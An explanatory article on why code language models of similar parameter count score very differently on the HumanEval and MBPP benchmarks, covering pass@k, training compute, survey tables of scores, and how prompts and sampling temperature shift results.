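# Why code models of similar size score so differently on HumanEval and MBPP

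## What do HumanEval, MBPP and a parameter count measure?

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises that researchers use to score language models on programming. Each exercise describes a small function in English. The model writes the function, and a computer runs it against test cases to see whether it works. In 2021, OpenAI published HumanEval and a Google team published MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems.

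People usually read such a score next to the model's size, meaning its number of parameters, and bigger models do tend to score higher. But in *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 27 models that turn natural language into code and found that HumanEval scores vary widely even among models of similar size. They attribute success to "Large Size, Premium Data, Expert Tuning", meaning large models and datasets, clean data, and well-chosen training settings. That sounds plausible, but a table of finished models can't establish it, because those models differ in almost everything at once. Zan and colleagues themselves call a completely fair comparison "almost impractical". Judging their claim first requires knowing what benchmark scores and parameter counts measure.

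### Parameters and tokens

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in that function that training sets. Developers write the parameter count in millions (M) or billions (B), so a "2.7B model" has about 2.7 billion parameters.

A model's parameter count depends almost entirely on its shape. The code models compared here are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers that each work on lists of numbers of a fixed length, called the width. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the count for the standard design as 12 × layers × width². *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022) describes PolyCoder, an open model from Carnegie Mellon with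 32 layers and a width of 2,560, for which the formula gives 2.52 billion. The model also needs a table with one row of numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries adds another 0.13 billion. The total is about 2.65 billion, close to the advertised 2.7B. The developers set this number before training begins, and nothing about the training changes it.

Kaplan and colleagues leave out the vocabulary table when they count parameters, while other teams include it. This changes the total by about 5% for a 2.7B model, but the difference can be much larger for small models. In the experiments of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the input and output vocabulary tables made up between 15% and 67% of all parameters. "The same size" is therefore less precise at 100 million parameters than at several billion.

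Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and predicts, often word fragments or symbols. The amount of code in a token varies with the tokenizer, which splits the text into these units. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced both HumanEval and a family of code models called Codex. The Codex tokenizer was adapted from one for ordinary prose, which handled the long runs of spaces in source code badly. Adding special tokens for those runs reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%. A billion tokens of Python in one model's training data can therefore contain noticeably more code than a billion in another's.

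### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the settings

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a large corpus, and after each batch of text the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. Nobody pairs requests with matching programs on purpose, but Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *CodeGen* that the model still learns to write programs from requests because some code on GitHub follows an English comment that describes what it does. They call this a weak and noisy signal, since comments are often missing, wrong or in an odd place, and they think it takes a lot of data and a large model to use it.

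Pretraining produces a base model. Developers make a fine-tuned model by training a base model further on a smaller, targeted dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. The distinction is blurry in practice. Chen and colleagues describe Codex as a fine-tuned version of GPT, OpenAI's general language model, but its fine-tuning ran for 100 billion tokens, more than twice the 39 billion used to pretrain PolyCoder. They were surprised to find that starting from GPT made training faster but gave no better result than starting from scratch.

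An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Xu and colleagues ran out of computing budget before PolyCoder completed one. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for applying the EU's AI Act, describes an unnamed 2.6B model trained for 164 epochs on 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Anyone comparing training runs needs to know whether a token figure includes repeated text.

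Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, rather than values learned in training. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the batch size is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. The number of layers and the width are hyperparameters too. Finding good values takes a lot of computation, because testing one properly means training a model with it. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources for a search and took most of PolyCoder's settings from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model for general text.

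Kaplan and colleagues found that, at a fixed parameter count, varying the number of layers and the width over a wide range changed a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) by only a few percent. But their models all learned from the same collection of web pages under much the same procedure. Competing code models don't share their training data and procedure in this way, so two with 2.7B parameters may still perform differently.

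### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same calculation and ignores the attention operation (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another) because it typically accounts for under 10% of the total operations.

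PolyCoder trained for 150,000 steps with a batch size of about 262,000 tokens, so D is about 39 billion. Training therefore took 6 × 2.7 billion × 39 billion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, which a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in a little over seven days.

This rule estimates the arithmetic in principle, and real usage varies with the implementation, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes while applying the same rule. The European Commission asks developers only for figures that they judge accurate to within 30%, which is precise enough to show that parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that processed 3.3 trillion tokens and used 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but processed 36 trillion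 tokens and used 1.3 × 10²³ operations, about 1.7 times as many.

### What is in HumanEval

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 Python problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which contained solutions to many existing exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval*, each record has an identifier, a prompt, a reference solution, a set of tests and the name of the function to call.

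The prompt is the opening of a Python function, made up of the signature (the function's name and inputs) and a docstring, an English description that often includes an example or two. The model has to write the body. One problem asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. In the docstring's example, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. Python counts positions from zero, so the function adds the 5 and the 7, and a correct body fits on one line. The 12B version of Codex solved this problem in about 17% of its attempts. It solved another problem, adding one to every element of a list, in about 90% of attempts, and a puzzle about undoing a simple letter-shuffling code in about 0.5%.

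A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem, about eight on average. Chen and colleagues preferred this to the older method of measuring how closely a program's text resembles a reference answer, because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. They also found that Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than its correct ones.

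### What is in MBPP

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Google, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 problems written by crowd workers and meant to be solvable by entry-level programmers. A typical problem asks, in a single sentence, for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its three tests check that the function returns true for 73 (2 × 37 − 1 = 73) and false for 70 and 23.

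MBPP gives the model no signature to complete. The model sees the tests instead, as *Dr. Boot* (2025), a thesis on program repair, points out, and has to take the function's name from them. The tests make a short description workable, but they can also be passed without solving the problem. A function that only checks whether its input equals 73 would pass all three tests above without reversing anything.

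Zan and colleagues measured both benchmarks, and their averages show how alike the answers are and how different the questions:

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 974 |
| Tests per problem | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Characters in the description | 451 | 79 |
| Lines in the reference solution | 6.8 | 6.7 |

An MBPP score usually covers only some of the 974 problems, and two scores can be based on different sets. The original division sets aside 10 problems as examples to place in the prompt, 500 for testing, 374 for fine-tuning and 90 for validation (checking progress during development). The Google team also checked part of the collection by hand and produced a cleaner subset of 426 problems. The public release of this "sanitized" version contains 427, of which 257 are for testing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)*.

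Both benchmarks test the narrow skill of turning a brief English description into a few lines of self-contained Python. Chen and colleagues compared some HumanEval problems to simple software interview questions, and expected a strong student fresh from an introductory course to solve more of the benchmark than Codex did. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can navigate an existing codebase or write code that others can maintain.

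### How pass@k works

A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one try and an incorrect one on the next. The standard score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes a problem's tests, averaged over all the problems.

The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs for each problem and see whether any of them works. Chen and colleagues rejected that method because the result depends too much on the luck of one draw. They generate a larger number of programs, n (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

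pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible handful of k programs from the n. The top counts the handfuls that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful is all wrong, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that it contains at least one success.

Suppose a model writes 5 programs for a problem and 2 of them pass. Three of the 5 fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. There are 10 ways to choose 3 of the 5 programs, and only one consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@3 from the 40% success rate, as 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, gives a biased estimate. If the model fails all 5 attempts at a second problem, its average over the two problems is 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.45 for pass@3.

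At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of programs that work. A model with a pass@1 of 30% may therefore solve some problems nearly always and others once in a while, rather than reliably solving 30% of them and failing the rest. A large k gives credit for occasional successes. With a 1 in 200 chance per attempt, Codex would solve the letter-shuffling puzzle at least once in about 39% of runs of 100 attempts. Someone then has to pick out the working program, and pass@k in effect assumes that person already has the tests.

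The choice of k can greatly change how capable a model looks. Zan and colleagues introduce the 12B Codex as able to solve 72.31% of HumanEval, but that is its pass@100, and its pass@1 is 28.81%. Comparisons between models mostly use pass@1, which is closer to what a programmer who asks once would get, though it still depends on test settings such as how random the sampling is.

### Two models with 2.7 billion parameters

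In 2022, Xu and colleagues reported a pass@1 of 5.59% on HumanEval for PolyCoder, and Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce reported 23.70% for CodeGen-Mono. Both models are transformers with 2.7 billion parameters, trained to predict the next token. With one try at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, PolyCoder would solve about 9 on average and CodeGen-Mono about 39.

Their training histories have much less in common. PolyCoder was trained from scratch on GitHub code in 12 programming languages, and only 2.5 billion of its 39 billion training tokens were Python. CodeGen-Mono was trained first on a large, mostly English text collection, then on code in six languages, and then on a large body of Python alone. Xu and colleagues also did not search for better settings for PolyCoder, and they stopped its training at 150,000 steps, less than half of the 320,000 in its default configuration. Its loss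 was still falling, which they took as a strong sign that longer training could have improved the model.

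## How far apart are models of the same size?

The gap between PolyCoder's and CodeGen-Mono's scores is not unusual for models of similar size. Zan and colleagues collected HumanEval scores for models with 12 million to 540 billion parameters. In every size range up to about 7 billion, the best model's pass@1 is at least three times the worst model's.

The survey attributes gaps in HumanEval and MBPP scores to differences in data and tuning as well as size.

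### How the survey supports its three factors

Zan and colleagues plotted pass@1 against parameter count for ten models and found that larger models generally do better. Individual families follow the same pattern. CodeGen-Mono's pass@1 on HumanEval rises from 12.76% at 350M parameters to 23.70% at 2.7B and 29.28% at 16.1B.

Models also wrote ten programs for each HumanEval problem, and larger models produced fewer programs with syntax errors. The 16.1B CodeGen-Mono wrote invalid Python only 6% of the time, yet about 71% of its programs failed the tests. Most of its failures were therefore valid programs that did the wrong thing.

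Zan and colleagues illustrate the role of data with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two general models with billions of parameters and weak scores. Both were trained on the Pile, a large text collection that contains relatively little code. The researchers also reviewed how the developers of five strong models cleaned their training code and found shared practices, such as removing auto-generated or unfinished files and filtering by file size, line length or a repository's star rating. Their evidence on tuning is mostly a comparison of published settings, such as learning rates.

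The data argument is incomplete because it rests on what five strong models have in common, and weak models may share those features. The survey lists PolyCoder and CodeParrot as trained on deduplicated code, yet both score poorly. It doesn't show how much any cleaning step affected scores.

### Scores by size range

The survey's two benchmarks come with different kinds of evidence. Zan and colleagues copied most of the HumanEval scores from each model's own paper. They ran most of the MBPP tests themselves, on the sanitized problems, with 100 programs per problem and one set of sampling settings. These are the lowest and highest pass@1 scores in five size ranges:

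| Parameters | Lowest, HumanEval | Highest, HumanEval | Lowest, MBPP | Highest, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85M–160M | GPT-Neo, 0.75% | PyCodeGPT, 8.33% | GPT-Neo, 0.26% | PyCodeGPT, 9.39% |
| 300M–770M | BLOOM, 0.82% | PanGu-Coder, 17.07% | BLOOM, 0.26% | CodeT5, 15.78% |
| 1.1B–1.7B | BLOOM, 2.48% | SantaCoder, 18% | CodeParrot, 1.29% | InCoder, 10.00% |
| 2.5B–3B | PolyCoder, 5.59% | PanGu-Coder, 23.78% | BLOOM, 2.25% | CodeGen-Mono, 28.80% |
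| 6B–7.1B | BLOOM, 7.73% | CodeGen-Mono, 26.13% | BLOOM, 1.01% | CodeGen-Mono, 33.70% |

GPT-Neo and BLOOM are general language models trained partly on code, and the others are code models. Near 100M parameters, the best HumanEval score is 11 times the worst, and near 2.7B it is a little over four times the worst. The ratio shrinks mainly because the worst scores rise from near zero, but the gap in percentage points grows from about 8 to about 18.

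Models of similar size still score very differently on MBPP when one team tests them all. Near 2.7B parameters, CodeGen-Mono scores almost 13 times as high as BLOOM 3B. This suggests that the HumanEval gaps don't come only from each team testing its own model in its own way.

Most of the models in the "lowest" columns are general models, which fits the idea that training on code matters most. But PolyCoder, which trained only on code, scores lower on HumanEval than the 2.7B GPT-Neo (6.41%), which trained mostly on other kinds of text.

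Some models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. SantaCoder scores 18% on HumanEval, the highest in its size range and nearly four times the 4.79% of a similarly sized GPT-Neo. On MBPP it scores only 3.65%, slightly below the same GPT-Neo. Both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so the reversal seems more likely to come from a mismatch between SantaCoder and the MBPP prompt format than from a real difference in ability.

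### Small models ahead of large ones

Scores vary so much among models of the same size that some small models beat far larger ones. PyCodeGPT, with 110 million parameters, outscores the 7.1B BLOOM on HumanEval, 8.33% to 7.73%. In the most extreme case, PanGu-Coder, a Python model from Huawei with 317 million parameters, reaches a pass@1 of 17.07%. The largest BLOOM reaches 15.52% with 176 billion parameters, about 555 times as many.

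The small model's lead over BLOOM 176B depends on how the developers trained it and on which of its scores one uses. *PANGU-CODER* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learned to predict the next token of ordinary Python code, and its pass@1 on HumanEval after 188 billion tokens was 10.37%. In the second, it saw only functions paired with their docstrings and learned to predict only the code, not the English. This is very close to the HumanEval task, and it raised the score to 17.07%. BLOOM 176B's score lies between the two.

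The team also helped the model during scoring. When a generated program failed because it lacked an import (the line that loads a code library), they added the import and ran the program again. They argue that many code editors do the same for human programmers, which is fair, but other teams may not have done it.

The small PanGu-Coder does better on the first attempt, but BLOOM 176B solves more problems when given more attempts. BLOOM reaches 32.20% at pass@10 and 55.45% at pass@100, against 24.05% and 34.55% for the small PanGu-Coder. Christopoulou and colleagues suspect that their second training stage taught PanGu-Coder to settle on a single solution for each problem, which made its answers less varied.

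In other cases, the smaller model's lead is more consistent. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, solves 18% of problems in one attempt, 29% in ten and 49% in a hundred, compared with 15.4%, 25.6% and 41.2% for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion.

Size still matters. The best HumanEval score rises from each row of the table to the next. No model in the survey with under 10 billion parameters scores above 27%, while PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion, scores 36%. Size seems to have affected how well the best models of 2022 could do more than how well any particular model did.

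### Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

Scores have gone up a lot since then, but models of the same size are still far apart. The most useful recent comparison is in *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on an 8B code model. It uses EvalPlus, a public testing toolkit that runs HumanEval and a checked set of 399 MBPP problems. *Stable-DiffCoder* (Fan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer model. Neither comparison includes Code Llama 7B, an older model from Meta, so its scores come from separate tests in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (Hasan, Waseem and colleagues, 2025).

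| Base model | Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 7B | 30% | 37% | Hasan and colleagues, plain prompt |
| StarCoder2 | 7B | 35.4% | 54.4% | EvalPlus |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7B | 47.6% | 70.2% | EvalPlus |
| OpenCoder | 8B | 66.5% | 79.9% | EvalPlus |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | 72.0% | 79.4% | EvalPlus, chat-style prompt |
| Seed-Coder | 8B | 77.4% | 82.0% | EvalPlus, plain prompt |
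| Stable-DiffCoder | 8B | 79.3% | 83.6% | EvalPlus, chat-style prompt |

Only the last two rows show scores that developers reported for their own models. For the other EvalPlus rows, the ByteDance team used scores from the Qwen2.5-Coder report where available and ran the remaining tests itself.

With one try per problem, StarCoder2 would solve about 58 of the 164 HumanEval problems and Seed-Coder about 127. Models trained on more tokens don't always score higher. OpenCoder scores nearly twice as high as StarCoder2, though it was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and StarCoder2 on at least 3.3 trillion.

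The Code Llama scores may not be directly comparable with the others because Hasan and colleagues used different software. When they tested StarCoder2 7B, their HumanEval score of 35% was almost identical to the EvalPlus figure, but their MBPP score of 45% was well below the EvalPlus one. Code Llama's 30% on HumanEval is therefore probably comparable with the other models' scores, but its 37% on MBPP is probably too low for a fair comparison.

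The order of the top models is uncertain. The ByteDance team found that Qwen2.5-Coder scored considerably higher when they wrapped each problem in the model's chat format, so they reported the higher figures. Stable-DiffCoder also had a chat-style prompt but Seed-Coder did not, and their HumanEval scores differ by 1.9 points, or about three problems. The order also changes when EvalPlus runs the MBPP problems with 35 times as many tests: OpenCoder leads with 70.4%, followed by Seed-Coder (69.0%), Qwen2.5-Coder (68.3%) and Stable-DiffCoder (67.7%). StarCoder2 gets 45.6% on those stricter tests, so the gap between the top and bottom of the list is clear.

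Some small models also outscore much larger ones. The same EvalPlus comparison includes two 70B models from Meta, Code Llama 70B, which scores 52.4% on HumanEval, and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 54.9%. OpenCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder all beat both on HumanEval with roughly a ninth of the parameters. Llama 3.1 70B does better on MBPP, where its 81.4% is about level with Seed-Coder.

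Newer models don't always score higher. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval and MBPP scores for its 7B code model only after fine-tuning. The instruction-following version scores 79.9% on HumanEval and 73.5% on MBPP, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, released in 2024, scores 87.2% and 84.7% on the same tests. The newer model does much better on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, with 24.6% against 14.4% on one edition. Its developers focused much of the training on long, multi-step software work, which HumanEval and MBPP don't measure.

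### Twenty small models under one test

Scores copied from different sources are hard to compare because some teams may have tested more generously than others. Hasan and colleagues at Tampere University avoided this problem by running every model themselves. They tested 20 open code models, released between 2022 and 2024, with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten programs per problem without seeing any worked examples, using the same sampling settings and scoring software.

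They ranked the models on three benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury, a Python benchmark that also measures how fast the programs run. They used two others, HumanEvalPack and CodeXGLUE, only to compare performance across programming languages.

Eight model families appear in the study in more than one size. These are the average pass@1 scores over the three ranking benchmarks for the smallest and largest member of each:

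| Family | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 0.4B: 1% | 2.7B: 3% |
| InCoder | 1.3B: 6% | 6.7B: 10% |
| CodeGemma | 2B: 28% | 7B: 49% |
| StarCoder2 | 3B: 42% | 7B: 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3B: 43% | 6.7B: 56% |
| Yi-Coder | 1.5B: 49% | 9B: 59% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 1.3B: 53% | 6.7B: 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5B: 54% | 7B: 65% |

Larger models score higher within every family, but size is a poor guide to scores across families. The 1.5B Qwen2.5-Coder ranks sixth of the 20 models. It beats the largest CodeGemma, StarCoder2, InCoder and PolyCoder models, as well as Code Llama 7B, which averages 37% and ranks 14th. InCoder 6.7B ranks 17th, behind every 1.3B model in the study except InCoder 1.3B.

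At 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder scores 28 points higher than Code Llama, while increasing Qwen2.5-Coder from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters adds 11 points. A good small model also needs less graphics memory. In these tests, the 1.5B Qwen2.5-Coder needed 6.6 GB and Code Llama 7B needed 23.6 GB.

The rank correlation between parameter count and place in the ranking is about 0.45, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Knowing a model's size helps predict its rank, but leaves most of the ordering unexplained.

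Hasan and colleagues' comparison of three size groups gives a less clear result than their conclusion that size "has a clear effect" suggests. The seven models of up to 1.5B parameters average 35%, the five between 1.5B and 3B average slightly less, at 32%, and the eight above 3B average 49%. The effect of group is statistically significant at pass@1 (p = 0.034), but in pairwise comparisons only the gap between the middle and largest groups passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap between the smallest and largest groups had a p-value of 0.087.

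Even the significant results are probably somewhat overstated. The test treats 60 scores as separate observations, but they come from 20 models with three scores each, and many of those models belong to the same family. For example, the two PolyCoder models lower the scores of two different size groups, presumably for the same reasons.

Hasan and colleagues describe all 20 models as base models, but OpenCodeInterpreter, which ranks first on pass@1, and Phi-1, a 1.3B model from Microsoft, are probably better described as fine-tuned. If so, part of their advantage comes from a stage of training that the other models didn't have. Phi-1's scores are also unusual, at 52% on HumanEval and only 22% on MBPP. The team couldn't rule out that some models were trained on benchmark problems.

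Hasan and colleagues conclude that "parameter count alone does not fully determine performance", and their data support this well. They add that architecture and training quality also play significant roles, which may be true, but they didn't measure either one.

### Why the gaps don't reveal their cause

The same problem affects every comparison of finished models. The models in the survey differ in size, architecture, training corpus, data cleaning, tokenizer, hyperparameters, and training hardware and software. Some, including PaLM-Coder, aren't public, so outsiders can't rerun them.

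GPT-Neo 2.7B scores 6.41% on HumanEval, while PanGu-Coder 2.6B scores 23.78%. Christopoulou and colleagues report that the models were trained on 420 billion and 387 billion tokens, respectively. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 6.8 × 10²¹ and 6.0 × 10²¹ operations. So neither size nor compute can explain why PanGu-Coder scores nearly four times as high.

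Several differences other than size could explain the gap between GPT-Neo's and PanGu-Coder's scores. GPT-Neo was trained on a mixed text collection, while PanGu-Coder was trained only on Python, with a second stage on paired docstrings and functions. PanGu-Coder also had an extra attention layer, a smaller vocabulary and a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) half as long. Its developers repaired missing imports before scoring. Some of these differences probably helped PanGu-Coder a lot, others probably did nothing, and the shorter context window may have hurt, but one pair of scores isn't enough to separate their effects.

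The second pair, PolyCoder and CodeGen-Mono, also has nearly equal parameter counts and about a fourfold gap in score. However, CodeGen-Mono used far more training compute: Christopoulou and colleagues estimate that it processed 650 billion tokens, about 17 times PolyCoder's 39 billion. Longer training might explain most of this gap, but it can't explain any of the first pair's gap. The reason models of the same size score differently may therefore vary from pair to pair.

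Models of similar size can have quite different architectures. The 7B IQuest-Coder has 14 layers with a width of 5,120, while Seed-Coder, with 8.2 billion parameters, has 36 layers with a width of 4,096. The two models also had different developers, training data and training schedules.

Even models that share most of their design are hard to compare. Stable-DiffCoder reuses Seed-Coder's architecture and data. Fan and colleagues took a partly trained Seed-Coder and continued training it with a different objective, in which the model fills in hidden tokens within blocks of four instead of always predicting the next one. This is about as close as finished models get to differing in only one way, but the two base models were tested with different prompts, and their HumanEval scores differ by only three problems.

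Salesforce's CodeGen models also come close to a controlled comparison. CodeGen-Multi 2.7B scores 14.51% on HumanEval, and CodeGen-Mono 2.7B, the same model after further training on Python, scores 23.70%. The two have the same architecture and parameter count, but the extra training both shifted the data toward Python and added about 150 billion tokens. Separating these effects would require training CodeGen-Multi on another 150 billion tokens of its original mixture and measuring how much its score improved.

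## How much of the gap comes from the way models are tested?

Published scores for a single model can differ as much as scores for different models. SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters, has a pass@1 of 3.65% on MBPP in the survey by Zan and colleagues, but 35.0% in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the Microsoft paper that introduced phi-1. If testing alone can change a score almost tenfold, it might also explain some of the gaps between models of the same size.

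### SantaCoder's two MBPP scores

Gunasekar and colleagues used developers' own scores whenever they could, so the 35.0% probably comes from SantaCoder's developers. Zan and colleagues ran the model themselves. The two setups have a lot in common:

| | Survey (3.65%) | SantaCoder's developers (probably 35.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Sanitized MBPP | Sanitized MBPP |
| Function signature in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
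| Tests in the prompt | No | No |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Programs per problem | 100 | 200 |

MBPP's original format shows the model the tests but no function signature. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), which translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other programming languages, hides the tests because they are also used to score the model, and adds a signature to supply the function's name. SantaCoder's developers used this version. The survey took its problems from *CodeT* (2022), a paper on getting a model to write tests for its own programs. CodeT also removes example inputs and outputs from the prompt, and Cassano and colleagues note that its MBPP prompts include a signature. So the problem subset, the signature and the visible tests probably explain little of the gap.

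Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, does differ. A temperature of 0.8 usually lowers pass@1, but it didn't ruin the other models' scores in the survey. CodeGen-Mono 2.7B scored 28.80% on MBPP at that setting. CodeGen-Mono 16.1B has a higher MBPP score in the survey (42.4%, copied from *CodeT*) than in Gunasekar and colleagues' table (35.3%). Its score is almost 12 times SantaCoder's in the survey, but about the same as SantaCoder's in Gunasekar and colleagues' table.

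In the survey, SantaCoder solved 3.65% of MBPP problems when given one attempt, 21.33% with ten and 41.92% with a hundred. It could evidently write correct programs for many of the problems but rarely did. A testing fault that spoiled most of its programs regardless of the problem would produce this pattern. The fault could be, for example, unexpected spacing at the end of the prompt or a rule that cut programs off in the wrong place. But this is a guess, and confirming it would take runs of SantaCoder that change one setting at a time.

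The survey's MBPP scores for BLOOM also look odd. They fall from 3.16% at 1.7B parameters to 2.25% at 3B and 1.01% at 7.1B, while BLOOM's HumanEval scores rise steadily over the same sizes. A faulty test setup is much more likely to lower a model's score than to raise it, so the survey's lowest MBPP scores are less trustworthy than its highest.

SantaCoder's HumanEval scores agree much better, differing by at most about seven problems. The survey gives 18%, and Gunasekar and colleagues give 14.0%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports 14.6% or 16.6%, depending on the sampling method.

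### Prompt changes worth several points

InCoder 6.7B has three different MBPP scores. Its developers reported 19.4%, Cassano and colleagues measured 15.5%, and the survey gives 21.3%, again copied from *CodeT*.

Cassano and colleagues point to two differences between their test and the developers'. They added function signatures and averaged over 200 programs per problem, while the developers generated one. They suspect that using a single program inflated the developers' score.

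Neither explanation is convincing. A signature should help a model, yet InCoder scored lower with it. Testing a single program per problem makes a score noisier but doesn't raise it on average, as long as the sampling settings are the same. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the problem counts as solved in 30% of such tests, so its average score is still 30%. Luck might account for a point or two of the difference, and the rest is unexplained.

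Adding two lines to the prompt and lowering the temperature to 0.1 raised the HumanEval score of StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters, from 33.6% to 40.8%, or by about 12 problems. The model sometimes produced effectively empty solutions, such as a comment telling the reader to insert code. Its developers therefore began every prompt with a file name suggesting a folder of solutions and a comment announcing a correct implementation of the exercise.

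The same prompting doesn't help every model. The comment slightly lowered the score of CodeGen-Mono 16.1B, to 28.1%, and the full prefix made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, the model StarCoder was built from. In Gunasekar and colleagues' table, StarCoder scores 49.5% on MBPP with the prompt and 52.7% without it. A team that searches for a good prompt for its own model but tests other models with a plain one can gain several points.

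Cassano and colleagues tested smaller changes to the prompt with a later version of Codex, on HumanEval problems translated into other languages. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments raised the score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 points in PHP. Leaving out the lines that name a function's inputs lowered the score by 8 points in Perl. In Python, removing the type annotations (notes on what kind of value each input is) made no significant difference.

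Scores on the original Python version of HumanEval seem fairly robust to small changes in the problems and prompts. Cassano and colleagues dropped three problems and tidied the format of the examples in others, yet still reproduced InCoder's published score exactly. For the 16.1B CodeGen-Multi they got 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% its developers reported.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varies the output format, persona and urgency in the prompt and compares the results on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. It generates one program per problem using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. This makes the result repeatable, but there are only 164 problems, so an effect of one or two percentage points would amount to just two or three programs.

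### How temperature changes a score

Temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities (p) of the possible next tokens before the software draws one:

new probability of a token = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.2 the formula raises each one to the fifth power, which makes likely tokens more likely and nearly eliminates unlikely ones. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero.

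A low temperature helps pass@1 because it makes the model less likely to sample a wrong token when it favors the right one. Suppose a program needs 50 tokens, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 98% and one wrong token 2%. At T = 1, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At T = 0.2, the odds in favor of the right token at each step rise from 49:1 to about 280 million:1, so the program is almost certain to be correct.

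A high temperature helps pass@100 because the model produces more varied programs. Suppose the model's most likely approach to a problem is wrong, and at T = 1 it uses the right approach only 2% of the time. The chance of using the right approach at least once in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. At T = 0.2 the chance is practically zero, because the model writes the same wrong program 100 times.

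Liu and colleagues tested most of their 26 models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. As expected, most models had their best pass@1 at 0.2 and their best pass@100 at 0.8. Zan and colleagues ran all their own MBPP tests at 0.8, so the survey's MBPP pass@1 scores somewhat understate what the models can do.

Their HumanEval tests were more generous. For models they ran themselves, such as CodeT5 and InCoder 1.3B, they tried ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the best result. PolyCoder's developers also sampled at several temperatures and picked the best value for each metric, so a poor choice of temperature doesn't explain PolyCoder's low score.

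Taking the best of several results raises a score partly because some temperatures suit a model better and partly because of luck. The effect of luck depends on how many programs the team generates. With 200 programs for each of 164 problems, random sampling shifts pass@1 by less than 0.3 points, and the luckiest of ten such results would typically be less than half a point too high. With only one program per problem, it could be as much as 6 points too high in the worst case, where the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem.

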